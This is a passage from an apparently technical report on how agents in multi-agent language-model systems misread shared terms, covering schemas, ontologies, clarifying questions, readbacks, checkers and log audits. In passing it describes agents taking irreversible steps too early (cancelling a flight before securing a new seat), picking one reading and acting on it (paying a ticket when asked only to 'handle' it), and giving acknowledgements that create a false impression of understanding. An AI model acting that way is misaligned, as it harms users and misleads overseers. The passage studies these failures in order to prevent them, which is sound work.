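The task states are more specific, but they have the same gap. Once a task is marked "completed", the agent must reject any further messages to it, but this rule doesn't define when the work counts as complete. The repair agent could close its task when a crew has joined the cable, or only after somebody has tested the line, and the grid agent would receive the same state either way. "Complete" came first on the short list because power could go through an unsafe line, so an operator shouldn't rely on the task state for that term. The repair agent's result needs separate fields for "work finished" and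 "line tested".

MCP lets software check more of the content. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a tool can publish an output schema that lists the fields it returns and their types. The tool's server must then follow the schema, and the agent's software should check each result against it. In the specification's weather example, the schema requires the temperature to be a number but gives the unit only in a free-text description, "Temperature in celsius". A result of 72 in Fahrenheit would therefore pass the check.

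A developer could add a maximum of 60, which would catch 72, but 50 °F (10 °C) would still pass as 50 °C. A required unit field works better, especially if it accepts only listed values. According to the list of changes for the July release (Model Context Protocol, 2026), output schemas can also use every keyword in the 2020 edition of the JSON Schema standard, so developers can write rules that link fields. For example, a rule could bar "announce normal use" from the permitted actions if the substation wouldn't survive another fault.

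Even a good schema may not reach the receiver. *MCP tool results*, an unofficial 2026 survey of 22 open-source MCP servers, describes a pattern in which developers declare an output schema in their code, but another software layer removes it and sends only text. An operator can check for this by inspecting what the receiving agent gets.

A2A lets operators attach agreed definitions through extensions, which add rules to the protocol and each have a unique address. An agent can mark an extension as required, which obliges other agents to understand and comply with it. *What are extensions*, vendor documentation from Aion, describes "profile" extensions that can require message data to follow a particular schema. An operator could publish "grid-status 3.2" this way and get an explicit refusal from any agent that doesn't support it. Declaring support commits an agent to the definitions but doesn't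 show how it classifies a fragile substation.

Zhou and colleagues argue that A2A and MCP put structure around human language without removing its ambiguity. They call for models trained from the start to exchange structured messages, but haven't built one. *Communication Boundary Failures in Multi-Agent Language Models* studies agents that choose from a fixed, finite set of meanings, so that the receiver gets a standard record whatever the wording. It focuses on the earlier decision of whether to send anything and to whom, which can go wrong even when the text is fluent and fits its schema. For example, if the grid agent sends the load limit only to the repair agent, the communications agent can't use it, even if the record is perfect.

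### Messages that name their ontology

Researchers worked on the same problem in the 1990s, when most agents were programs that followed logical rules. They developed the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) and, later, the Agent Communication Language of the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA). Zhou and colleagues explain that these languages gave every type of message preconditions and expected effects. For example, the sender of a FIPA "inform" message must believe its content, and the expected effect is that the receiver comes to believe it too.

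That defines what it is to inform somebody but not what "stable" covers, so both languages had a field for naming an ontology, a formal list of concepts with definitions and relations. The grid agent's message would have had the type "inform", the content "stable(substation-7)" and an ontology such as "city-grid". The ontology field serves much the same purpose as "grid-status 3.2".

The approach will probably work less well for language models than it did for those agents. A rule-based agent applies a formal definition mechanically, so two agents with the same rules and the same facts reach the same conclusion. A language model reads the definition as text, and other text in its context can affect how the model applies it. An operator can recover some of this reliability by having ordinary software apply the definition and pass only the result to the model. For example, the software could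 compute "restricted" from the load limit.

A shared ontology also has to exist before the agents can use it. When two organisations have each built their own, someone has to match them by listing which concepts correspond. Matching programs compare the names of concepts, their places in the two structures and the cases that fall under them. Names alone are not enough. For example, the grid agent and the communications agent each apply "stable" to two of the five substation states, but only one state is on both lists. A program that compared only names would treat the two concepts as identical, while one that compared cases would find that they share just one of the three states that either agent calls stable.

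### Working out correspondences through interaction

Agents can also build shared concepts while they work. Van Diggelen, Beun and colleagues proposed ANEMONE, a method for doing this, in 2006. The agents begin with a small shared vocabulary and add to it only when it can't express something they need. The sender first tries to define the new concept in shared terms. If that isn't possible, it gives examples of what the concept does and doesn't cover, from which the receiver learns to classify further cases. The shared vocabulary stays small because the agents never try to merge everything they know.

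The grid agent would convey most of what it means by "stable" with two well-chosen examples: the fragile substation, which counts as stable, and the substation one fault from collapse, which doesn't. An operator can put the same examples in a definition file for language models, where they are likely to be more useful than another paragraph of explanation.

Euzenat has studied what happens when agents begin with a faulty list of correspondences. His experiments use a simple game:

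1. Two agents have different ontologies and a list of correspondences between them, some of them wrong.
2. The agents meet an object that both can examine.
3. One agent classifies the object and uses a correspondence to translate its answer into the other's ontology.
4. The other agent compares this answer with its own classification.
5. If the two conflict, the agents remove or weaken the correspondence that caused the error. In later versions of the game, they can also propose a replacement.
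6. They repeat the game with new objects and partners.

In simulations published in 2017, the agents eventually stopped making mistakes, and every correspondence that remained was correct. They may not have found every correspondence that exists, because removing a doubtful one also ends the mistakes.

Chocron and Schorlemmer, also in 2017, dropped the requirement that agents examine an object together. Their agents use different vocabularies but know the rules of the task. If the rules say that a crew must report a repair before anyone restores power, an unfamiliar word sent before the repair probably doesn't mean "restore power". The agents give each possible translation a weight and adjust the weights according to whether an exchange breaks the rules or continues. In simulations, agents could learn a list of translations from scratch or repair an existing one.

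Both methods rely on feedback, which the message about Substation 7 lacks. The communications agent can't examine the substation, and its announcement breaks no rule of the exchange. An operator could supply the feedback offline by having the agents play Euzenat's game with records of past incidents.

With more than two agents, matches between terms that look right in pairs can still clash. Suppose the communications agent's "stable" matches both the grid agent's "stable" and the repair agent's "in service", and "in service" matches the grid agent's "energised". Together, these matches imply that "stable" and "energised" mean the same thing to the grid agent, which in fact distinguishes them. Heng searched 45 public networks of matched ontologies for clashes of this kind and found them in 23, assuming that two names within one ontology always refer to different things. Agents with partial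 views merged concepts in 40 tasks and left hidden clashes in nine. Checks on pairs found none of these clashes, while a check on the whole network removed them all but somewhat reduced the quality of the repairs.

These clashes can occur only when the links form a loop. If every agent translates only to and from one central list, there are no loops, so checking each agent against the list is enough. Ten agents then need ten sets of correspondences instead of 45.

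### Choosing a form for each handoff

A fixed record takes time to design and maintain, but it can be worthwhile even for a rare handoff when nobody can undo the result. Suppose, for illustration, that maintenance takes four hours a month, and that agents misread one free-text message in 200 but never misread the record. If a misreading takes an hour to fix, the record saves an average of 0.005 hours per message, so it takes 800 messages a month to make up for the maintenance time. If a misreading causes 1,000 hours of damage, the record saves an average of five hours per message, so one message a month is enough.

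| | Easy to reverse | Hard or impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | A typed record with a few fixed statuses | A versioned record with tested fields, and software that blocks actions the record doesn't permit |
| Rare | Free text that includes the facts the receiver needs | A versioned record for the facts that control the action, free text for the rest, and confirmation before acting |

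For rare, reversible handoffs, a glossary in both agents' instructions is an appealing compromise because it takes little effort, but the agents can still interpret a word in a definition, such as "normal", differently. Entries work better when they give a number or a pair of contrasting cases.

The main argument against records is that they limit what an agent can report. Suppose Substation 7 is running on a temporary transformer that overheats in direct sun. No field covers this. An agent writing free text would have explained the problem, but one that has to choose from a fixed list may send only "restricted". The operator can allow the value "other", which should halt any automatic action, and add a field for notes. Notes bring back some of the ambiguity that the record removed, so no program should treat them as permission to act.

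Direct evidence for these choices is limited. Heng's experiments tested whether including a crucial fact in a message made a difference, and compared limits that agents could see with limits that software enforced. They did not compare a record with a sentence containing the same facts. An operator can test this by giving the communications agent the same incidents in both forms and counting the wrong announcements in its drafts. If the two forms do equally well, the record may still be worth using for irreversible actions, because ordinary software can check it before the action runs.

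## Deciding when an agent should ask what a term means

Even a good record leaves some words for the receiver to interpret. The receiver can ask the sender what a word means, but it will do so only if something prompts it to, and a receiver that has misread the word usually has no such prompt. An instruction to "ask if anything is unclear" would probably not have helped the communications agent, because nothing in the message looked unclear.

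### How often models ask

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) found in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* that language models presume common ground. They took conversations in which one person taught, supported or tried to persuade another, and had GPT-3.5 write that person's next message at each turn. The model's messages were 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain a clarifying question, a follow-up question or an acknowledgement. In the emotional support conversations, people asked a clarifying question in about 3% of messages and GPT-3.5 never did. A prompt meant to close the gap raised the model's rate of clarifying questions to only about 1%, and it didn't ask them where people had. The same prompt raised its rate of follow-up questions to 42% of messages, compared with 28% for people.

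Newer agents vary widely in how often they ask for missing information. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 sessions each of simulated office work with some necessary information removed. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the problem of misread terms because it separates ambiguous information from missing information. It tests five models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4, on 48 tasks, each written in one complete version and six incomplete ones.

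| Part of the task | Runs that asked when it was ambiguous | Runs that asked when it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 13.2% | 31.8% |
| Context, such as which data source to use | 11.7% | 15.6% |
| Constraints on what the agent may do | 5.8% | 4.9% |

Agents were more than twice as likely to ask about a missing goal as about an ambiguous one. This is consistent with the idea that a gap is easier to notice than a second possible meaning. Agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with the complete task and 25.0% with an ambiguous goal. Their questions went unanswered, but Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers would have raised success only to 31.6%, because agents asked in so few runs. The agents were asking a user, not another agent, so the rates may not be exactly the same in handoffs between agents.

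How often a model asks also depends on its harness, the program that manages its context and tool calls. These runs used four harnesses, and DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of the incomplete tasks under one and in 3.0% under another. An operator therefore has to test the whole system rather than rely on a model's reputation for asking.

An agent that asks more often doesn't necessarily ask at the right time. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. The agent should act in one task of each pair, but a single change in the other means it should refuse or ask. An agent that always asks or never asks fails every pair. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 models stayed below 50%. A model's skill at the tasks had little to do with how well it judged when to act, so an operator shouldn't expect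 a more capable model to fix the problem by itself.

### When a question is worth its cost

Because the receiver may not notice its own misreading, the operator has to decide in advance which handoffs call for a question. Four quantities are enough for a simple rule:

- *p* is the chance that the receiver misreads the term.
- *r* is the share of misreadings that a question would fix.
- *L* is the loss from a misreading.
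- *c* is the cost of asking.

Without a question, the expected loss is *pL*. With one, the system pays *c* every time and still suffers the misreadings that the question fails to fix, so the expected loss is *c + p(1 − r)L*. The second figure is smaller when:

*p × r × L > c*

Suppose a misreading of "stable" creates 200 minutes of extra work for staff, a question fixes 80% of misreadings, and asking takes half a minute. If the chance of a misreading is 3%, asking saves 0.03 × 0.8 × 200 = 4.8 minutes on average, far more than the half minute it takes. If the chance is 0.2%, asking saves only 0.32 minutes and isn't worth it. Asking breaks even when the chance is 0.5/(0.8 × 200), or about 0.3%.

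The operator can take *p* from the term test. In the invented results for "stable", the communications agent disagreed in two of the 60 cases where the grid agent would have used the word, or about 3.3%. Asking can still be worthwhile after a term passes the test, because a term can pass a 5% limit with a true contradiction rate close to 5%, and at that rate a question would save 8 minutes. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below the break-even point, the operator would need about 960 comparisons with no contradictions.

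Good estimates of *r* are harder to find. Even with a complete answer, the agent can fail for other reasons. In the AM-Bench runs by Huang and colleagues, some agents asked about an ambiguous goal and then failed. When the same agents had complete information from the start, they succeeded at those tasks about 60% of the time. With *r* at 0.6, the question about "stable" would still save 3.6 minutes. The result depends more on who answers. If the question takes ten minutes of a duty manager's time, the break-even point rises to about 6%, and a 3% chance no longer justifies asking.

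The operator should do the calculation once for each risky term and handoff, then write the result into the receiver's instructions or the surrounding software. The agent should not estimate *p* itself during a task. A communications agent that reads "stable" as "fixed" has no reason to give a high figure, so under the rule it would not ask in the cases where asking would help.

The communications agent would do better to ask about a case on which the two readings of "stable" differ, such as "Can Substation 7 carry its full load now?" Either answer settles what the announcement should say. If it asked "What do you mean by 'stable'?" instead, it would get a definition, which it could also misread.

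### Why irreversible actions change the answer

When nobody can undo an action, the loss from a misreading is usually much larger. If the second blackout would cause a loss of 10,000 minutes of work, asking saves 16 minutes on average even when the chance of a misreading is only 0.2%. The break-even chance of a misreading drops to about 0.006%. No practical test could show that a term is misread less often than that, so the simplest policy is to ask every time before such an action.

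Timing matters as well, because an answer can't change what the agent has already done. Gulati and colleagues express this as a limit on the value of information, which is how much an answer would improve the result:

*VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(t))*

*VOI(0)* is the value of an answer at the start, *VOI(t)* is its value at time *t*, and *C(t)* is the share of actions so far that depended on the missing information. If nine-tenths of the communications agent's actions depended on its reading of "stable", the answer's value falls from 4.8 minutes to at most 0.48, and the question is no longer worth half a minute. The formula weights all actions equally, but in practice almost all the harm comes from publishing the announcement, so the agent has to ask before then.

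To measure the effect of delay, the researchers inserted the missing information at fixed points during a task. On a set of short tool-use tasks, they recorded how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. The success rate was 40% when the agents never learned the goal. It rose to 78% when they learned it a tenth of the way through, almost as high as the 80% they reached with full instructions from the start. By 70% of the way through, learning the goal no longer helped. Late answers about inputs, such as which file to use, could lower the success rate. Agents that received one near the end succeeded 25% of the time, compared with 33% for those that never received it. Some of these figures rest on very few tasks. The models that chose to ask did not do so until, on average, 43% and 50% of the way through their work.

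Liu and colleagues describe an agent that recognises a problem too late. A user asks it to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next departure. The agent cancels the flight, finds no suitable seat, and only then reports the problem to the user, who now has no booking.

Their benchmark sorts tools by whether they look something up, check something or change something. An operator can use the same division to decide when an agent must stop and wait for an answer. The communications agent can draft its announcement while it waits, because it can throw the draft away, but it needs the answer before it uses the tool that publishes the announcement.

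### A checker between the agents

If the receiving agent can't tell that it needs to ask, another program can watch the handoff and ask instead. Lin and colleagues developed AgentAsk to do this, based on their review of 824 execution logs. Their annotators sorted the handoff errors into four types, with good agreement (kappa = 0.84).

| Error type | What goes wrong | Share of errors in the logs | Resolved by one question in later tests |
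|---|---|---|---|
| Signal corruption | A wrong value, unit or structure is passed on as fact | 36.8% | 75.4% |
| Data gap | The message omits a detail that the receiver needs | 29.1% | 82.5% |
| Referential drift | A name or symbol comes to refer to different things | 27.3% | 58.3% |
| Capability gap | The receiver lacks the skill or tool for the task | 6.8% | 49.5% |

The 27.3% for referential drift includes errors in which an agent loses track of what a symbol stands for, so it is not the rate at which agents misread each other's terms. In the worked example, a mathematics problem says that a character called Tank found 20 fewer eggs in his second round than in his first. An agent loses track of which symbol stands for which character and subtracts the 20 from someone else's total, although nobody disagrees about what a word covers.

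Some misread phrases also fall under other types. In another example, the researchers class an agent's reading of "one quarter of the remainder" as a quarter of the whole book as signal corruption. If a repair agent reported a job as "complete" without mentioning that nobody had tested the line, an annotator might well call that a data gap. The true number of term mismatches could therefore be higher or lower than the figure.

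AgentAsk sits outside the agents and leaves their workflow unchanged. At each handoff it works as follows:

1. It reads the message, the task, the names of the sender and receiver, and the recent exchange.
2. It decides whether to ask anything. Usually it should let the message through.
3. If it asks, it chooses which agent to ask and writes one short question.
4. The reply goes to the receiver before the work continues.

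The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to do this in two stages. First, a stronger model labelled handoffs from logs of failed tasks, stating whether a question was needed, whom to ask and what to say, and the small model learned to imitate the stronger one. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards. The small model gained a point for each question that made a further question unnecessary and lost a point for each question that didn't. It also lost reward for asking repeatedly, and gained some for following the required format and for a correct final answer.

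In the last column of the table, a question counts as having resolved an error if AgentAsk determines that no further question is needed. Nobody checked separately that the two agents then had the same reading, so 58.3% is not a reliable value for *r*.

Lin and colleagues tested agents running on GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, on mathematics, general knowledge and programming. They report accuracy gains of up to 4.69% and added delay and cost of less than 10%, but no single version achieved both the largest gain and the low added delay and cost.

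| Checker | Average gain in accuracy | Added cost | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4 to 4.7 points | 18% to 44% | 21% to 40% |
| The trained small model | 3.3 to 3.5 points | 3% to 10% | 3% to 19% |
| GPT-4o-mini, untrained | 0.8 to 1.1 points | 14% to 19% | 14% to 23% |

The last row suggests that clearer messages explain only part of the gain. When the checker was the same model as the agents, accuracy rose by about one point. A stronger checker can also give hints through its questions. In one example, AgentAsk asks whether a function should handle empty text, which nearly tells the programming agent where its bug is. The trained model learned from a stronger one, so it may also have picked up some of this skill.

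AgentAsk would probably not have flagged the message "Substation 7 is now stable". Its instructions list warning signs such as missing ranges, mismatched units and unclear pronouns, and the message has none of them. An operator who builds a similar checker should give it the short list of risky terms and tell it how each agent uses them.

Another kind of checker examines the receiver's proposed action instead of the message. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) introduces one that checks whether the user's request and other available evidence support the action. This includes checking whether the agent has arbitrarily picked one of several readings, for example by paying an overdue ticket when the user only said to "handle" it. On one benchmark, a language model simply asked to judge the actions misjudged 44.3% of the bad ones,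 while the new checker misjudged 2.1%. On a second benchmark, the error rate fell less, from 32.4% to 18.7%.

These tests concern users and agents, but the method would also suit the substation message. A checker could object that "stable" isn't enough to justify telling residents to use power normally. But the checker is also a language model, so it might read "stable" the way the communications agent does and miss the problem.

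### When the doubtful word is already marked

Agents do much better once somebody has pointed out the word that might be misread. *LexiCoord* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game for two people and four language models, two from the LLaMA family and two from Mistral. Each player sees a sentence with an ambiguous word and picks one meaning from a set. If they don't all agree, they go through a round of clarification and choose again.

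All six players agreed immediately in about 70% of games, and after further rounds in another 29%. The other 1% ended without agreement, usually because the two people disagreed early on and some models then reinforced the split.

This game leaves out much of the difficulty of a real handoff, because the players know which word is ambiguous and what it might mean. The communications agent would have had to work out both. The result also measures agreement rather than correctness, since six players can settle on the same wrong meaning. In the formal version, the leader announces a reading at the start, which may draw the others towards it.

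An operator can still use the approach for terms on the short list. Whenever "stable" appears in a handoff, for example, software could show both agents the two known readings, have each choose one without seeing the other's choice, and hold the message if the choices differ. This catches only differences between readings the operator has thought of.

### Reading back the next action

In a readback, the receiver restates a message and the sender checks the restatement. Pilots read clearances back to air traffic controllers so that the controllers can catch misheard numbers. Repeating the words works there because both sides already agree on what they mean. Between agents, the words usually arrive intact but may be understood differently, so the receiver has to restate the message in a way that shows how it interpreted the words.

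| The communications agent's readback | What the grid agent can learn from it |
|---|---|
| "Understood." | That the message arrived |
| "Substation 7 is stable." | That the message arrived intact |
| "Substation 7 is operating normally." | Little, since the agents may also differ over "normally" |
| "I will tell residents that they can use power as usual." | That the receiver expects the substation to carry its full load |

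*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) examined logs of people using AI assistants and found that the assistants gave too many acknowledgements and rarely asked for clarification, which created a false impression of understanding.

Repeating "stable" proves nothing because a receiver would write the same sentence under either reading. If the chance of a misreading was 3% before the readback, it is still 3% afterwards. A statement of the next action differs between the readings. Suppose the grid agent objects to nine out of ten wrong actions and never to a right one. If it approves the action, the chance that the receiver has misread the message falls to:

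*(0.03 × 0.1) / (0.03 × 0.1 + 0.97) ≈ 0.3%*

The main advantage of this method is that neither agent has to suspect that they understand the word differently. The grid agent only has to notice that the substation can't supply what the announcement promises. But it may approve the announcement without checking. Reid and colleagues list conformity bias, the tendency of agents to reinforce one another's errors instead of judging independently, among the main risks of multi-agent systems. The request should therefore be "Compare this announcement with the current load limit" rather than "Is this correct?" If the handoff is a typed record, ordinary software can make the comparison.

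| Method | What has to happen for it to catch "stable" | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Question from the receiver | The receiver suspects the word, or its instructions list it | A receiver with the wrong reading rarely has a reason to ask |
| Question from an outside checker | The checker knows that the two agents use the word differently | It adds cost at every handoff and may share the receiver's reading |
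| Readback of the next action | The sender, or software with the sender's data, sees that the action is unsafe | The sender may approve without checking, or may not know enough to judge |

When a term is known to be risky, having the receiver ask a fixed question takes the least effort. A readback is better before an irreversible action because it can also expose a misreading that nobody predicted. The operator has to decide what happens if no reply comes. For example, the communications agent could publish the cautious notice, which asks residents to limit their use, and hold back the other.

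No published experiment seems to have measured how well readbacks work between language model agents, so the 90% in the calculation is an assumption. An operator can estimate the real figure by giving the grid agent a mix of safe and unsafe announcements based on past incidents and counting how many of each it approves.

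## Auditing logs for misread terms

Questions and readbacks can stop a misreading only if they happen before the receiver acts. They will miss some misreadings, which an operator has to look for in the logs afterwards. The message alone won't show that a word was misread, so the operator has to reconstruct how each agent read the word and then look at what the receiver did.

### The procedure

1. **Record the handoff.** Save the message, both agents' instructions and model versions, the text each agent had retrieved, and the receiver's next action.
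2. **Extract candidate terms.** Software finds every handoff that contains a term from the short list. A language model can suggest others.
3. **Reconstruct the two readings separately.** An LLM judge, which is a language model that reads logs and labels what it finds, states how the sender used the term after seeing only the sender's side. In a fresh session, it states the receiver's reading after seeing only the receiver's side.
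4. **Compare the receiver's action with the sender's reading.** The question is whether the action would make sense if the term meant what the sender meant.
5. **Send conflicts to a person.** The reviewer should know the sender's field well enough to say what the term covers there.
6. **Replay the handoff.** Replace the term with the sender's definition, run the receiver again, and see whether its action changes.

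No published study seems to have tested this procedure as a whole, but several have tested parts of it.

### What to record

Many logs keep only what the agents wrote. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, with everything each agent received and produced, and had language models look for the step that caused each failure. Their standard method found the right step in 30% of cases with the full record and in 19% without the inputs. They also examined 184 failures that Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) published with *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, where the logs contain only outputs. They judged that a developer couldn't reliably identify the cause in at least 21% of these.

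Inputs probably matter even more for misread terms, because the two readings often come from them. For example, if the communications agent had retrieved announcement templates that use "stable" to mean "fixed", a log of its messages wouldn't show those templates. Chen and colleagues captured such inputs without changing the agents, using a small program that sits between the agents and the model and copies every request and response.

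The record should also include the version of any definition file, since a replay requires it. It should also show when the receiver did nothing, because an execution agent that reads "high-risk" too narrowly causes harm by failing to act on cases it should have handled.

An agent may act on a message it received many steps earlier, so it isn't always obvious which message led to which action. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) uses a model to estimate which earlier events each event depends on, then checks at most two of those sources per event. This meant examining 13% to 23% as many handoffs as checking every pair. On three sets of logs, it located the faulty step at least as often as the full search did.

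### Keeping the two readings apart

As in the term test, the judge should sort cases instead of writing definitions. To reconstruct the sender's reading, the judge gets the grid agent's instructions, its data and the message, and marks which of the five substation states "stable" could describe. To reconstruct the receiver's reading, the judge marks the same list using the communications agent's instructions, its retrieved templates and the same message.

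Separate sessions matter because a judge that has seen from the grid data that the substation is fragile may assume the communications agent knew this too. The judge also shouldn't see the receiver's action at this stage, so that the action remains independent evidence for the next step.

| | The action fits the sender's reading | The action conflicts with the sender's reading |
|---|---|---|
| **The readings match** | Nothing to review | Probably another fault, such as a wrong record or an ignored message |
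| **The readings differ** | A mismatch that did no harm this time; add the term to the list for testing | A likely misreading; send it to a person and replay it |

The closest tested equivalent is the check that Guo and colleagues run on each handoff. Their model chooses among nine labels, including ones for faithful use of a source, misinterpretation of it, and an error passed on from earlier. In one case, a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the US presidents' birthplaces that were farthest apart, but the next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy. Adding these labels to a map of the dependencies between steps modestly increased the share of faulty steps found, by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points. Their model saw the whole log at once, so the experiment doesn't show whether separating the two sides helps.

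### Replaying the handoff

Zhang and colleagues call an error decisive if correcting it would have turned the failed run into a successful one. A replay applies the same idea to a single term. The operator restores the receiver to its recorded state, disconnects any tool that could affect the real world, and changes only that term.

Besides the replay, the operator should run the original message again, because the receiver might have acted differently the second time anyway. The operator should also run a version that replaces the term with the reading the judge attributed to the receiver. Without that version, a change in behaviour might only mean that the agent is more careful with longer messages. The results below are invented.

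| What the communications agent receives | Replays in which it announces normal use |
|---|---|
| "Substation 7 is now stable." | 18 of 20 |
| "Substation 7 is now within technical limits, but can't yet carry its full load." | 1 of 20 |
| "Substation 7 is now repaired and can carry its full load." | 19 of 20 |

Here the agent treats "stable" almost exactly as it treats "repaired", which is strong evidence of a misreading. If it had announced normal use in 17 of 20 replays even when given the sender's definition, the cause would be something else, perhaps an instruction to reassure the public. If the original message had produced the announcement in only two replays, the failure would look like a rare accident, and 20 replays would be too few to explain it.

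Chen and colleagues tested re-running on whole failures. Their system picked suspect steps, re-ran the agents from those points, and analyzed what would have happened if a step had gone differently. This raised the share of correctly identified steps from 30.3% to 33.3%. Re-running to test a single word may work better, since the operator already knows what to change, but this remains untested.

### The Gradient Institute's advice

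The Gradient Institute report that contains the substation example also suggests how to investigate it. Reid and colleagues propose that an operator could:

- have an LLM judge scan the conversation logs for ambiguous or context-dependent terms such as "stable"
- have a judge inspect the receiver's reasoning trace when the messages don't explain a failure
- ask an agent to state its current view of the task, which may expose a difference from what other agents assume
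- vary the phrasing, the permitted message length and the amount of context in a simulation, and measure the effect on the grid
- track how often the communications agent asks about ambiguous terms, and whether terms that nobody clarified go together with bad outcomes such as a second blackout.

The report presents these as options and describes no trial of them. A scan for ambiguous terms doesn't detect whether they were misread, so on its own it would flag every handoff that contains "stable". Varying the phrasing is more informative because it shows the effect of changing one thing, as a replay does. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying a failure rate found in simulation by a safety factor before applying it to a real system. They say the factor should be larger when there is less reason to trust the simulation, but give no values.

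To judge whether unclarified terms are linked to bad outcomes, an operator has to compare the runs that went badly with the others. If nobody clarified "stable" in 80% of the runs that ended in a second blackout, that figure means little until the operator knows the figure for the other runs. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of comparison for debates between agents. At least one error occurred in 91.2% of 500 successful debates. Reasoning errors occurred in 35% of both successful and failed debates, so finding one in a failed debate explains very little. A wrong framing of the problem persisted through the debate in 60% of failures but only 8% of successes.

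A clear difference may have a cause other than the wording. The grid agent probably writes "stable" mostly during outages, when a blackout is more likely regardless of the word it uses. An operator should therefore compare outages with other outages, or assign the wording at random in a simulation.

### How much there is to review

Suppose a log contains 10,000 handoffs, and the receiver misread a term in 200 of them. Suppose also that the judge catches 80% of those 200 and wrongly flags 5% of the other handoffs.

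| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real mismatch | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| No mismatch | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 650 flags, about 25%, mark real mismatches. Sound handoffs outnumber mismatches by 49 to one, so even a small rate of false flags among them produces more flags than the mismatches do.

The judge is still useful. If a person needs ten minutes to review a handoff, reviewing all the flagged ones takes 108 hours, or about 41 minutes for each real mismatch found. Someone reading handoffs at random would have to review 50 on average to find one mismatch, which would take more than eight hours.

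Limiting the audit to terms on the short list can reduce the work further. Suppose 2,000 of the handoffs contain such a term, including 180 of the 200 mismatches. The judge would then raise 235 flags, of which 144 (61%) are real. Review would take 39 hours instead of 108 and find 16 fewer mismatches. The operator can use some of the time saved to have a person read every handoff that leads to an irreversible action, whether or not the judge flagged it.

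The judge flags 6.5% of handoffs, which overstates the true misreading rate of 2%, while the 160 confirmed cases understate it at 1.6%. To estimate how many the judge missed, a person has to check a random sample of the unflagged handoffs. The 40 missed cases are about 0.4% of the unflagged handoffs, so a sample of 300 would contain about one of them.

If the reviewer finds one missed case, scaling up gives an estimate of about 31 missed cases and a total of 191, which is close to the truth. But one case is weak evidence, and the exact 95% upper bound is 147 missed cases, which would put the overall rate at about 3.1%. There is also a 28% chance that the sample contains no missed cases, and an operator might then wrongly conclude that the judge misses nothing. A sample of 1,500 would contain about six missed cases and lower the bound to about 74, but reviewing it at ten minutes each would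 take 250 hours.

A common shortcut estimates the true rate from the judge's error rates, without reviewing the flags:

*true rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)*

With the numbers above, this gives (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 2%, which is correct. But if the operator believed the false-flag rate was 4%, the estimate would be 3.3%, and at 6% it would be 0.7%. So the shortcut is unreliable for rare mismatches unless the operator knows the false-flag rate very precisely.

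Reid and colleagues advise measuring a judge against human labels on the system it will audit, and repeating this after any meaningful change to either. Because mismatches are rare, this requires labeling many handoffs. A random sample of 500 would include only about ten mismatches, and if the judge caught eight of them, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 94%. An operator can get more cases by planting known mismatches in copies of real logs, but planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones.

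### How reliable judges are

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) sorts failures into 14 types in three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of results. An LLM judge applied the labels. An online summary of the paper, *multi agent systems fail like organizations*, reports that the judge agreed with human labels 94% of the time (kappa 0.77), and that kappa was 0.79 on two further systems.

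Accuracy alone is a poor measure of how well a judge detects a rare problem. The invented judge above is 94.7% accurate, even though three-quarters of its flags are wrong. A judge that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate. The invented judge's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.36. Cemri and colleagues' judge had a much higher kappa, but on a different task.

None of their 14 types is a misread term. The nearest seems to be failure to ask for clarification, which *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) describes as proceeding despite ambiguity. According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an earlier version of the study classed about 37% of failures as misalignment between agents. That category also includes wandering off the task and ignoring what other agents say, so the figure doesn't show how often agents misread terms. The error types in AgentAsk's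 annotated logs don't show this either.

Pitre and colleagues checked their automatic labels against human ones on 200 failed debates. The automatic labels had F1 scores of 0.91 for broad categories and 0.84 for finer ones. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of real cases that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1. But some categories were very common, such as problems with recovering from an error, which appeared in 94.9% of failed debates. It is much easier to score well on a label that nearly always applies than on one that applies to 2% of handoffs.

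The false-flag rate could also be higher than the 5% in the example. In tests by She and colleagues, a plain LLM judge intervened in 31.2% of the office tasks that the agent had completed successfully. Their own checker, which looks for evidence supporting each action, intervened in 13.0%. These figures count whole user tasks rather than handoffs. Not all of the interventions were mistakes, because an agent may take an unjustified step in a task that ends well. Still, if a judge wrongly flagged 13% of sound handoffs, the 10,000 handoffs would yield 1,434 flags, of which only 11% would be correct.

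### How well models trace a failure to its cause

Finding the step that caused a failure is harder than labelling the kind of failure. The table shows how often a model named the same agent or step as the reference label.

| Study | Logs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Natural failures, outputs only; best method on each measure | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | Natural failures with full inputs | 65.9% | 30.3% |
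| Guo and colleagues, 2026 | Natural failures of one hand-built system, Magentic-One | 58.6% | 31.0% |
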